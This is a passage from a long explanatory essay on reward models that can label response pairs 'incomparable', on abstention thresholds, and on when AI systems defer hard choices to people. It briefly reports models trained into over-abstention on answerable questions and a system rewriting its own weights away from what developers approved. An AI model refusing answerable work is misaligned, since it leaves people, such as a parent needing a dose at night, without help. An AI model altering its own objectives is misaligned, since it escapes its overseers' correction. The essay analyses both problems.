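The four-label model can distinguish the differences (3, −3) and (0, 0), but a reward model that only adds the scores could not, because both sum to 0.

It also passes the small improvement test. If the differences start at (3, −3), the first response can be improved by 1 on both criteria. When the improved response is compared with its old version, the most probable label is "first better", at 51 per cent. When it is compared with the other response, the differences are (4, −2), and "incomparable" still has a probability of 90 per cent. After another improvement of the same size, that probability is 82 per cent.

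The last row of the table, with differences of (3, 0), shows a fault. The first response is more helpful and just as safe, so it dominates, yet "incomparable" is the most probable label. This happens because the standard deviation is large whenever the differences are unequal, even if none is negative. Drago and colleagues prove that with two criteria and β at zero or below, keeping γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71) prevents this. If γ is 0.5, the probabilities in the last row become 55 per cent for "first better" and 22 per cent for "incomparable", while the probability of "incomparable" for (3, −3) is still 58 per cent.

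### What the fourth label costs in training

Drago and colleagues set three requirements for any model with these four labels:

- If one response is better by the same large amount on every criterion, "better" is the most probable label.
- If the responses are equal on every criterion, a tie is the most probable label.
- If the differences are large and equal in size but don't all favour the same response, "incomparable" is the most probable label.

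They then prove that, with two or more criteria, no model can meet all three and also have a convex loss. The loss is the usual one, −log of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's label. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training that always moves downhill ends at the lowest point. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference.

The numbers above show why the loss is not convex once the fourth label is added. When an annotator calls a pair incomparable, the loss is 0.08 if the model's differences are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 1.95 at (0, 0), halfway between them. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The full proof shows that the only way to avoid this is for every label to have the same probability all along the line through these points, so a tie could not be more likely at the centre than elsewhere on the line.

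Training can therefore stop in a local optimum, a dip that isn't the lowest point. For scores that are linear in a fixed set of features, like ArmoRM's heads, Drago and colleagues bound the error, which they measure as the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the learned ones. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds for N labelled pairs have this form:

at the lowest point: error ≤ C₁ / √N

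at any local optimum: error ≤ C₂ / √N + C₃ × (share of pairs that are incomparable)

The constants grow with the number of criteria and features. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the terms with √N but doesn't change the last term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for datasets with many conflicts, which are the ones the model is meant for. These are upper bounds, so the real error may be much smaller.

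An earlier version of the model appears in a master's thesis, Bianconi (2025), *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*. In one experiment, a simulated expert labelled 44,850 pairs, and ten training runs ended with losses between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7. This close agreement is some evidence that the loss does not have many local minima of different depths, but the runs could all have missed the global minimum.

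Bianconi also tried to keep the loss convex by giving "incomparable" a constant score. Ties also have a constant score, so the model can no longer distinguish the two labels. Dropping ties leaves an ordinary tie model with "incomparable" in place of "tie". On 5,000 labels simulated from the thesis's main model, the convex version's predictions diverged from the true probabilities about 16 times as much as the main model's did.

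With only two criteria, Drago and colleagues can find the lowest point of the loss by solving a finite number of convex problems. That number stays manageable only if there are few features, and a language model's internal state has thousands. This may not matter much to developers of neural reward models, because even the Bradley-Terry loss isn't convex in the network's parameters when training adjusts the whole network, and people still train on it successfully.

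### Which score is helpfulness?

A bigger problem is that the labels may not be enough to determine the separate scores. The annotator never says which response is more helpful or which is safer, so the model has to infer the criteria from the overall labels. These labels depend only on the sum and the standard deviation of the score differences, so they can't distinguish between sets of scores for which both quantities are the same.

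With two criteria, the only such change is to swap them, since (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sum and spread. The model recovers two scores but does not identify which one is helpfulness. A developer could find out by looking at a few responses.

With three criteria, the ambiguity is much worse. Differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so all four labels have the same probabilities in both cases. But with (3, 0, 0) the first response dominates, while with (−1, 2, 2) the criteria conflict. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of scores explain the labels equally well. Each set is a different mixture of the true criteria, and only the sum of the scores is certain.

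The labels also can't determine the conflict sensitivity, γ, even with two criteria, because doubling the conflict between the scores and halving γ leaves every label probability unchanged. The developer therefore has to fix γ in advance. If the true value is 0.35 and the developer sets it to 0.7, the learned scores understate the conflict by half. Policies trained on every weighting of those scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, would then in effect cover only the true weightings from 25 to 75 per cent. Each policy would still be Pareto-optimal, except possibly at the two extremes. With three criteria, that guarantee holds only for weightings near equal, and with more than three it covers almost nothing.

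The only test of the model so far is a small simulation. An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, with one reward for reaching a target in the bottom-right corner and another for being near the top row. Drago and colleagues generated 2,000 routes of 20 steps, drew 5,000 pairs and had a simulated expert label them. The model recovered both rewards closely. When they added a third reward for avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two recovered rewards, as the theory predicts.

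The simulated expert chose its labels using the same four-label model, and training used the true value of γ. The experiment therefore shows what follows when the model's assumptions hold, but not whether people label pairs this way. Drago and colleagues leave experts who don't fit the model to future work.

Developers of language models can avoid the ambiguity by asking annotators about each criterion directly. They could train helpfulness and harmlessness scores on separate labels, put them on a common scale, and use the four-way labels only to fit γ, α and β. With the scores fixed, the loss is convex in those three numbers, and γ is no longer ambiguous.

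This takes more labels, since every criterion needs its own. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce the number needed. It treats each combination of a response pair and a criterion as a separate question, and selects the questions whose answers should change the policy most. With 1,800 labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 when the questions were chosen at random. With five criteria the results were 69.55 and 69.46, a difference within the noise. Selecting questions this way can therefore help a lot with two criteria, but the evidence that it helps with five is weak.

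### Can an optimiser notice a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify incomparable options at all, because they are built to optimise. This is the Identification Problem. (Whether an agent could settle such a choice after noticing it is a separate question.)

The argument covers the two standard ways to pursue several objectives. The first is to combine them into a total. For example, a self-driving car's planner adds up weighted penalties for safety, comfort and progress, and takes the path with the lowest sum. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct. With any such total, either one option scores better than the other or the two are equal, so a total can't represent two options as incomparable.

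The other way is to find the Pareto front without choosing among the options on it. Researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers did this, and left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. But two options on the front aren't necessarily incomparable. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front because each is better in some respect, even though the choice between them is easy. Options that a person finds exactly equal can also be on the front.

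Wang also rejects using a model's probabilities to judge whether a choice is hard. A model that gives two options 50 per cent each may lack information, or the options may be equal. The Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation.

This argument is sound against relying on one fixed total, or on dominance alone, but it goes too far as a claim about everything designed as an optimiser. Fitting the four-label model is also optimisation, and the fitted model can still return "incomparable" because that is one of the labels it learns to predict. Wang accepts that a system could in theory learn this from people's labels, but objects that predicting what people say is very different from deliberating about the options. That difference may matter for an agent that makes its own decisions. A reward model is meant to predict the judgement of careful people, so prediction is enough if the labels are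 good.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's own remedy needs no new labels. It builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, in which several orderings of the options can be permissible. The system contains several reward models, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights, and ranks one option above another only if all the models do. Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test it.

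For the painkiller answers, suppose again that the permissible weights on helpfulness run from 0.4 to 0.6, so we only need to check those two values.

| Answer | Total with 0.4 on helpfulness | Total with 0.6 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The order is C, B, A at 0.4 and A, B, C at 0.6. Every pair among the three switches order, so the ensemble doesn't rank them against each other. All three rank above D, even though C doesn't dominate D.

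Whether an ensemble is slower and more expensive than a single model, as Wang expects, depends on how developers build it. If a reward model already returns a score vector, they can apply two sets of weights to the same scores with almost no extra computation. Training several complete reward models would take far more computation and could give worse results, because the models would also disagree when one of them made a mistake.

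Noise is a problem even with a single score vector. If one version of an answer scored 0.01 higher on helpfulness and another scored 0.01 higher on harmlessness, the ensemble's members would disagree about which was better, and the ensemble would report the two as incomparable. It reports a tie only if every member gives both responses exactly the same total, which almost never happens with decimal scores. The four-label model handles this better, because a small conflict gives "incomparable" a low score, so "tie" can score highest. An ensemble could get the same benefit by reporting a tie whenever each member's two totals differ by no more than a small margin.

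The ensemble resembles robust optimisation, a set of methods for making decisions when some numbers are uncertain. Wang says robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while the ensemble assumes that no single set is correct. The two can also lead to different actions. A common robust method picks the option with the best worst case. The lowest totals in the table are 0.54 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.50 for C, so this method sends B, the compromise that no single weighted sum would choose, while the ensemble gives no answer.

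### Two methods, one boundary

For two criteria, the ensemble and the four-label model are more closely related than they look. Let δ₁ be the difference in helpfulness between two responses and δ₂ the difference in harmlessness. A member of the ensemble that puts a weight of ½ + t on helpfulness and ½ − t on harmlessness sees a total difference of

(½ + t) × δ₁ + (½ − t) × δ₂ = (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + t × (δ₁ − δ₂)

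Suppose t can be anything from −s to s. The member least favourable to the first response sees (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 − s × |δ₁ − δ₂|. All the members therefore prefer the first response exactly when

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 > s × |δ₁ − δ₂|

In the four-label model, set β to 0 and leave ties aside. "First better" is then more probable than "incomparable" exactly when

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 > γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2

The two conditions are the same if γ = s × √2.

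| Weights on helpfulness | s | γ | Which pairs are ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | 0 | All, unless the totals are equal |
| 40% to 60% | 0.1 | 0.14 | Those on which the whole range agrees |
| 0% to 100% | 0.5 | 0.71 | Those where one response is better on both criteria |
| −21% to 121% | 0.71 | 1 | Only some of those |

When s is 0.5, the condition requires the smaller of the two differences to be above zero, which is Pareto dominance except for pairs that are equal on one criterion. The matching γ is 1/√2, the limit that Drago and colleagues found by a different method. The last row shows why the worked example goes wrong. A conflict sensitivity of 1 amounts to consulting members who give one criterion a negative weight, so they count an improvement on it as a fault and object to some responses that dominate.

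The conflict sensitivity γ is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be translated into a range of weights. If developers fitted γ to annotators' labels and got 0.28, with β near zero, they could report that the annotators behave as if any weight from 30 to 70 per cent were reasonable.

The connection extends to d criteria, where the four-label model draws the same boundary as an ensemble of all the weightings within a distance of 2γ/d from equal weights. This explains why Drago and colleagues find that the model can both meet their three requirements and always rank dominating responses only when there are two or three criteria.

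The difficulty comes from the requirement about conflicts. With five criteria, one criterion must be able to block a ranking even when the other four favour the same response by the same amount. This requires a weighting that gives that criterion more than half the total. Equal weights are 20 per cent each, so the range must extend at least 30 points upward. The model's range is symmetric, so it also extends 30 points downward, to −10 per cent. With three criteria, the weights only have to move about 17 points from 33 per cent, and none becomes negative.

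A developer could reasonably give up that requirement instead. If one answer is much clearer, more correct, more complete and more polite than another but somewhat too long, few people would call the two incomparable. An ensemble also avoids the problem, since its range doesn't have to be symmetric.

### How many pairs stay unranked?

Strict dominance ranks fewer pairs of responses as the number of criteria grows. With d independent criteria, each equally likely to favour either response, the probability that one response wins on all of them is 2 × (½)^d = 2^(1−d). That is 50 per cent for two criteria and about 6 per cent for five. For the nineteen criteria in ArmoRM, it would be one pair in 262,144.

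A narrow range of weights does much better than a wide one. This comparison assumes that the differences on each criterion follow a bell curve of the same width, and that each weight in the narrow range stays within a fifth of its equal share. Each weight is then between 40 and 60 per cent for two criteria, and between 16 and 24 per cent for five.

| Criteria | Ranked by dominance | Ranked by the range of weights |
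|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 6% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 85% |

These figures use the same kind of range as the four-label model, extending equally in every direction from equal weights. Under dominance, disagreement on any one criterion prevents a ranking, so each added criterion leaves fewer pairs ranked. With a narrow range of weights, a criterion can prevent a ranking only when the two responses' totals are close. The share of incomparable pairs therefore depends much more on the width of the range than on the number of criteria.

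Real criteria are correlated, and the correlation can be positive or negative. *HelpSteer2*'s criteria mostly rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common. The relationship between helpfulness and harmlessness is less predictable. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* found that training for each one changes a model's parameters in moderately similar directions. This suggests that the two criteria partly agree, although it doesn't measure how often their scores conflict on a pair. But most pairs in *HelpSteer2* failed Xu and colleagues' consistency test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

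Vu and colleagues report that training only on pairs where one response dominates the other, which excludes every conflicting pair, can make the trained policy worse.

### Who sets the range?

Wang argues that pluralists about value can't defend a precise weight, such as exactly 50:50 for efficiency and fairness. Even ethicists who agreed on everything else might consider several weightings acceptable. That is plausible, but the ends of a range of acceptable weights are as hard to justify as a single weight.

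A mistake at the edge of a range may do less damage than a mistake in a single weight. A range that is slightly too wide leaves a few extra pairs unranked, while a single weight that is slightly wrong makes the system rank some pairs the wrong way round, with no sign that they were close. A range that is too narrow also has this problem. For example, with weights from 49 to 51 per cent, A ranks above C.

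The same range of weights also can't suit every prompt. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The instructions score higher overall, 0.60 to 0.46, if helpfulness gets 60 per cent of the weight, but the refusal scores higher, 0.64 to 0.40, if helpfulness gets 40 per cent. An ensemble with the range from the painkiller example would therefore classify the two as incomparable. That would be wrong, because no acceptable weighting for this prompt gives harmlessness as little as 40 per cent. The range has to depend on the prompt, much as the single weights from ArmoRM's gating network do.

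Developers could set these ranges themselves or estimate them from annotators' four-way labels. Estimating them lets the people who judge the responses also determine when a ranking is justified. But the annotators may not represent the people the system affects, and an average over annotators can hide a minority with much stricter limits on harm. If developers recruited experts instead, they would face Wang's objection that a small elite lacks democratic legitimacy. That objection is weaker for questions about dosing, where expertise matters, than for questions about how much risk to strangers a user's benefit justifies.

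### Can annotators use the fourth label?

Estimating the range from labels works only if all annotators use "incomparable" to mean the same thing. Wang thinks it is hardly feasible to teach a large pool of annotators to do this. The concept is unfamiliar, and applying the label correctly requires distinguishing incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty, which philosophers find difficult.

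Annotators may not need the concept of incomparability, though. In the gift-card experiment, most participants whose choices best fitted incomplete preferences chose differently when options were tied than when they couldn't rank them. Drago and colleagues also cite Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), who show theoretically how to separate indifference from indecisiveness using the pattern of a person's repeated choices.

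An annotation tool could use the small improvement test in the same way. If an annotator can't choose between A and C, the tool later shows C alongside A+, a slightly improved version of A. An annotator who found A and C equally good should now pick A+, so one who still can't choose probably didn't find them equally good. This takes an extra comparison for each unranked pair, and a person or a language model has to write an A+ that is clearly better than A.

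Uncertainty is harder to rule out, because an annotator who knows too little about the drug would also fail to choose both times. None of the four labels means "I don't know", so such annotators would probably use "incomparable", and the model would learn that the criteria conflict where the annotators only lacked information. Drago and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason to abstain and incomparability as the result of a conflict between the objectives, but an annotator's click doesn't show which one led to it. Adding an "I don't know" label would help, as would asking a pharmacist to judge the same pair.

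Even with some errors, the fourth label would be useful because, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it can distinguish annotators who are each torn between two answers from annotators who disagree with each other. Torn annotators would often click "incomparable", while the nurse and the crisis-line volunteer would rarely click it. A developer could then see which problem to solve.

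## When should a system abstain, and what should it do instead?

A system that classifies painkiller answers A and C as incomparable still has to respond to the person who asked. Most research on abstention deals with an easier problem, in which a right answer exists but the system is uncertain what it is.

### The threshold for answering

The basic rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *a* for abstaining. If the system is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *a*.

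Developers who train language models usually write the costs as rewards. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The average reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above one half, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold in *TIAR* and point out that it does not depend on how hard the question is. A developer can raise it by increasing the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer receives a reward of −λ, the model should answer only when p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 80 per cent for a penalty of 4 and about 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

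A Bradley-Terry reward model with a 50 per cent threshold would never abstain, because the more likely winner of a pair always has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. With a penalty of 4, the model would abstain whenever the two scores differ by less than 1.39.

Abstaining lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system decides. Suppose a reward model's confidence on five pairs is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. If it ranks all five, its expected error rate is 24 per cent. If it abstains on the last two, coverage drops to 60 per cent and the expected error rate drops to about 12 per cent.

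### Abstaining on a fixed share of pairs

A developer may not know what an abstention costs, but may know how many cases reviewers can check. If they can check 200 pairs in every 1,000, the system has to rank the other 800. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, prove that the best rule is then to abstain on the pairs with the highest risk of error. Their method works with any trained ranker:

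1. Convert the ranker's scores into three probabilities for each pair: the first item is better, the second is better, or they tie. The Rao-Kupper model is one way to do this.
2. Estimate the risk as 1 minus the largest of the three.
3. On a separate set of pairs, which don't need labels, find the cutoff that leaves the required share below it.
4. Abstain on any new pair whose risk is above the cutoff.

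Ferrara and colleagues tested this on four datasets of search results, with coverage from 99 down to 70 per cent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose as the system abstained more, but abstaining on random pairs made no difference. Actual coverage stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. The proportion of ties among the remaining pairs hardly changed, so the method wasn't just discarding ties.

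How well abstention works depends on how the system measures risk. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, did worse than random abstention when the probabilities came from the Bradley-Terry approach. Entropy can differ even when the risk of error is the same. The probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 carry the same risk of error as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set has much higher entropy.

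These were search rankings, but the method needs only scores, so it should transfer to reward models. Ferrara and colleagues also assume that the person who receives a difficult pair can rank it correctly. A reviewer with better information often can, but not if the two items are incomparable.

### Do language models abstain when they should?

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests language models on 20 datasets. The questions that call for abstention include ones with no known answer, missing context, a false premise or outdated information. Subjective questions are also included and come closest to incomparability, although one person may still have a clear preference. Pan and colleagues report that results on the benchmark showed no direct relationship between how well models abstain and how accurately they answer.

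Ordinary training gives models little reason to abstain. When they learn from problems with checkable answers, a correct answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and still got more than 10 per cent wrong.

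Later results are more mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon's own experiment shows that a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. It tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Each prompt gave a threshold, and some also told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

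| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the "I abstain" instruction | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra instruction greatly changed how often the models abstained, but the threshold had almost no effect. The models' poor sense of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

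Training can help a model learn when to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but the model then abstained on a third of the problems. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a smaller model abstain on everything.

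Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. At a threshold of 75 per cent, it answered 1 per cent of questions, but also asking for a short reply raised that to more than 90 per cent.

Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was true, used labelled examples to convert that judgement into a probability, and kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The system answered 46 per cent of questions at a threshold of 50 per cent, and 4 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent. But when the labelled examples came from a different dataset, the system sometimes did worse than always abstaining. Developers therefore need labelled examples that resemble the questions users will ask.

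### Why confidence doesn't reveal incomparability

Suppose a reward model gives response A a 52 per cent chance of beating response C. What the system should do depends on why the choice is close, and we can't tell why from the probability.

| Reason for the even probability | Effect of more evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It moves toward one answer | Find out more, or ask someone who knows |
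| Tie | It stays near one half | Send either |
| Conflict between criteria | It stays near one half | Depends on the stakes, the time available and who has authority |

A confidence threshold would make the system abstain in all three cases, but it can also miss a conflict. If the reward model prefers A to C with 90 per cent confidence because annotators tended to pick longer answers, no ordinary threshold would make the system abstain.

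Chow's rule also assumes that one of the available answers is right. If responses A and C are incomparable, ranking either above the other is a mistake, but sending one of them to the user may not be. A reward model should therefore leave the pair unranked, even though a chatbot may still have to choose one to send.

### Five ways to respond

The system should first remove any answer that another one clearly beats, such as D. It then has several ways to handle A and C:

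- **Pick at random.** This is fast and favours neither answer, but a user who doesn't like the result can ask again. Someone who wants A has an 88 per cent chance of getting it within three attempts.
- **Follow a fixed default.** Users get the same answer each time, and somebody can review the rule in advance. The cost always falls on the same people, such as careful parents if the default is C.
- **Show several answers with their trade-offs.** This works well for holiday plans. With the painkiller, showing A and C together gives everyone the dangerous amounts, so it amounts to sending A.
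- **Ask the user.** The reply may supply missing information, or the user may decide which criterion matters more. But users can lie, and they have no special authority over risks to other people.
- **Hand the choice to a person.** This makes someone accountable for the decision, but it takes time and money.

Suppose a chatbot on a pharmacy's website has only A and C to choose from. It has time to ask who the medicine is for and why the user wants the figures. If the user turns out to be a nurse, that may resolve the conflict in favour of A. If the reply doesn't resolve it, the chatbot shouldn't leave the decision to the user, because one risk is that the user is planning an overdose. It can describe the two kinds of answer without revealing the figures, then pass the question to a pharmacist.

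Suppose an automated phone line has to choose between the same answers within three seconds, with no pharmacist available, so it needs a default chosen in advance. The developer might choose C because a caller can still contact a pharmacist later, whereas nobody can take back the figures in A. But that is a reason to think C is the better answer, and the harmlessness score may already include it. Having a fixed default also helps, whichever answer it is, because callers can't change the outcome by ringing again and a named person has approved the default.

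Philosophers disagree about whether a system may toss a coin. Chang holds in *Human in the Loop!* that a random choice is always permissible when options are incomparable, but that when they are on a par, how they compare never makes one permissible. Other reasons, such as saving time, could perhaps still allow the phone line to toss a coin. This distinction is hard to apply because a label recording that annotators couldn't rank a pair doesn't show whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

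Wang looks at how much the choice matters. Picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona seems fine, but Sartre's student shouldn't toss a coin over whether to leave his mother. This approach is more useful to developers, who can estimate the stakes more easily than they can settle the theory of parity. It also fits Chang's dessert example better, since few people would object to tossing a coin between pie and sorbet.

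### Leaving the choice to people

Chang proposes the Parity Model, also called the Parity Framework, in which a system flags hard choices and people settle them. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives hiring as an example. The system compares candidates on the employer's criteria, and when two are on a par it alerts the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in this case, and its decision changes how the system compares later candidates.

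The idea depends on Chang's account of commitment, which Goodman summarises. When reasons don't settle the choice between two options, a person can commit to some feature of one option, and this creates a new reason to choose it. A person can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it.

A commitment about one pair of responses might also change how a reward model ranks others. Suppose a committee of pharmacists accepts any harmlessness weight from 40 to 60 per cent, which leaves A, B and C unranked. The committee then commits to sending C instead of A. Only weights above about 52 per cent agree with that decision, and if the developer keeps only those, C also beats B, although the committee never considered that comparison. Someone should therefore check what else a commitment changes before applying it.

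UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, supports the Oxford project with an AI safety grant. The team, which includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine, planned one year of work with simplified models. It is also prototyping an app that helps people with personal choices. The app identifies whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values involved, and asks what they can commit to. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes these plans but gives no results.

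Goodman draws a more restrictive conclusion from the same theory:

1. Machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number.
2. Options on a par can't be represented that way.
3. To settle a hard choice, someone has to create a new reason by committing to an option.
4. Only people, as moral agents, can make such a commitment, so there are choices that AI cannot and should not resolve.

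Goodman argues that learning from human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because a preference may not exist until the person chooses. He cites psychological research in which people ranked options differently depending on whether researchers asked them to choose or to name a price.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. One definition requires men and women with similar characteristics to get similar outcomes. Another requires both groups to have the same chance of a positive outcome. Goodman thinks that some definitions are on a par, and cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions can't in general all hold at once. But the proof shows only that developers must give up at least one condition, and one definition could still be better than the others for a particular job.

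The first two steps apply to reward models with a single score, but a model with several scores can return "incomparable" as a label. The remaining claim, that a system can't commit, doesn't rule out every automated decision. If pharmacists commit to C as the default, the phone line can carry out their decision. Goodman also accepts that some hard choices are small, such as where to go on holiday, and it is hard to see why delegating those would be wrong.

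Goodman also leads an early-stage project to build algorithms that recognise hard choices facing senior military commanders. The project is consistent with his argument because the commanders would still make the choices.

### When a system should defer

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for letting people leave options unranked. It uses the assistance game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a machine that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who allows or blocks the action.

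Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the machine defers to someone who always decides correctly, the result is +4 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. If the person decides wrongly with probability q, deferring is worth

½ × (1 − q) × 4 + ½ × q × (−2) = 2 − 3q

The machine should then defer only if q is below one third. If it were certain that the action was worth +4, any chance of the person making an error would make deferring worse than acting. So when the person is fallible, the machine has a reason to accept supervision only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

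Forced choices interfere with this. A pharmacist who finds A and C incomparable but has to pick one may pick A on Monday and C on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes complete preferences will model such a person as partly irrational. In the example, this raises the machine's estimate of q and gives it less reason to defer. A near-tie could explain one reversal. But if the pharmacist still wavers after several noticeable improvements to A, a single utility function can fit the choices only if the pharmacist is modeled as error-prone.

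One remedy is to let people keep both options and to learn several utility functions from the results. This separates two reasons for not choosing. Someone may have one utility function and fail to notice small differences, or may have several that disagree. In a simulated example, a statistical model recovered two utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, apart from changes of scale that wouldn't alter any choice. The simulated person followed the rule the model assumed, so the example doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

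### What has been built

Methods for abstaining under uncertainty are much further along than methods for hard choices.

| Proposal | What exists | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on the riskiest pairs (Ferrara and colleagues) | Working code | Four search-ranking datasets |
| Penalise wrong answers in training (Mohamadi and colleagues) | Trained models | Logic, mathematics and medical questions |
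| Apply a threshold outside the model (Moon) | Working system | Short factual questions |
| Learn several utilities from choices (Benavoli and colleagues) | Proofs and a statistical model | Simulated choices |
| Flag hard choices for people (Chang) | Project with toy models, app in development | No reported results |
| Rank only when several weightings agree (Wang) | Conceptual sketch | Not tested |

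### Delays, referrals and refusals

Some decisions can't wait for a person. Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create serious hazards. Wang therefore suggests concentrating on decisions that are neither frequent nor urgent. Developers can settle some urgent cases in advance, as with the phone line, but a car encounters situations nobody planned for.

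Even without time pressure, there may be too many cases to refer to reviewers. With two criteria and weights from 40 to 60 per cent, about 13 per cent of pairs remained unranked under the earlier assumptions. A service that handles a million conversations a day, each with one pair of candidate answers, would therefore refer about 130,000 pairs a day. At two minutes per pair, reviewing them would take more than 4,000 hours a day.

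A developer could limit referrals by adapting the rule for bounded abstention. The system would refer the 1 per cent of pairs most likely to be incomparable, rather than the pairs with the highest risk of error, perhaps giving priority to pairs with the highest stakes. All the others would still need a default.

Referral also doesn't guarantee a better decision. A pharmacist on the day shift may choose A and one on the night shift C. The answer would then depend on when the user asked, which is about as arbitrary as a coin toss and takes longer. The pharmacists need a way to record their decisions and follow them consistently.

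Refusing is also a choice that can do harm. A parent with a feverish child at three in the morning may need a dose, and a chatbot that withholds all its answers leaves the parent to guess. The usual reward of 0 for abstaining ignores this. If abstaining costs the user k, answering pays when

p > (λ − k) / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining does no harm, a system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent confident. If abstaining does enough harm to lose 2 points, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A developer who trains the system with a reward of 0 for abstaining will therefore make it too cautious wherever people urgently need an answer.

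Training can also teach a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model on preference pairs that favoured "I don't know" over wrong answers. It abstained so often on one dataset that its accuracy was only 69.6 per cent, while models trained in other ways scored above 87 per cent.

### Can a system settle a hard choice?

Wang's Resolution Problem would remain even if a system could identify every hard choice. People can often deliberate until they prefer one option, without learning anything new about either. A system can pick an option, but Wang argues that current AI agents can't settle the choice this way because they would have to change their own objectives, and they lack the autonomy to do that.

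If the phone line tosses a coin and sends C, its weights stay the same, so it may send A to the next caller. A developer could make it consistent by letting it change its weights to match each pick, but the changes would then follow from a coin toss rather than a reason. Chang and Goodman would presumably say that the system still hadn't committed to anything.

A system that rewrites its own weights after every hard choice could drift far from what its developers approved, one small change at a time. This risk exists whether or not a more capable system could commit, which is a philosophical question. Wang accepts that giving AI this much autonomy involves trade-offs that are hard to assess. For decisions such as what to tell people about overdoses, it is safer for the system to propose a change and a person to approve it.

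## Does a system that leaves options unranked choose badly over time?

A system that finds painkiller answers A and C incomparable can send either one without making a mistake. But critics of incomplete preferences worry about systems that make several choices in a row, because such a system can end up with something worse than it started with, even though its preferences allowed every step.

### A swap for the worse

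Suppose a chatbot revises its answer several times and compares each new draft only with the current one. Its first draft is A+, the slightly improved version of A.

1. It replaces A+ with C. Neither is better, so its preferences allow the swap.
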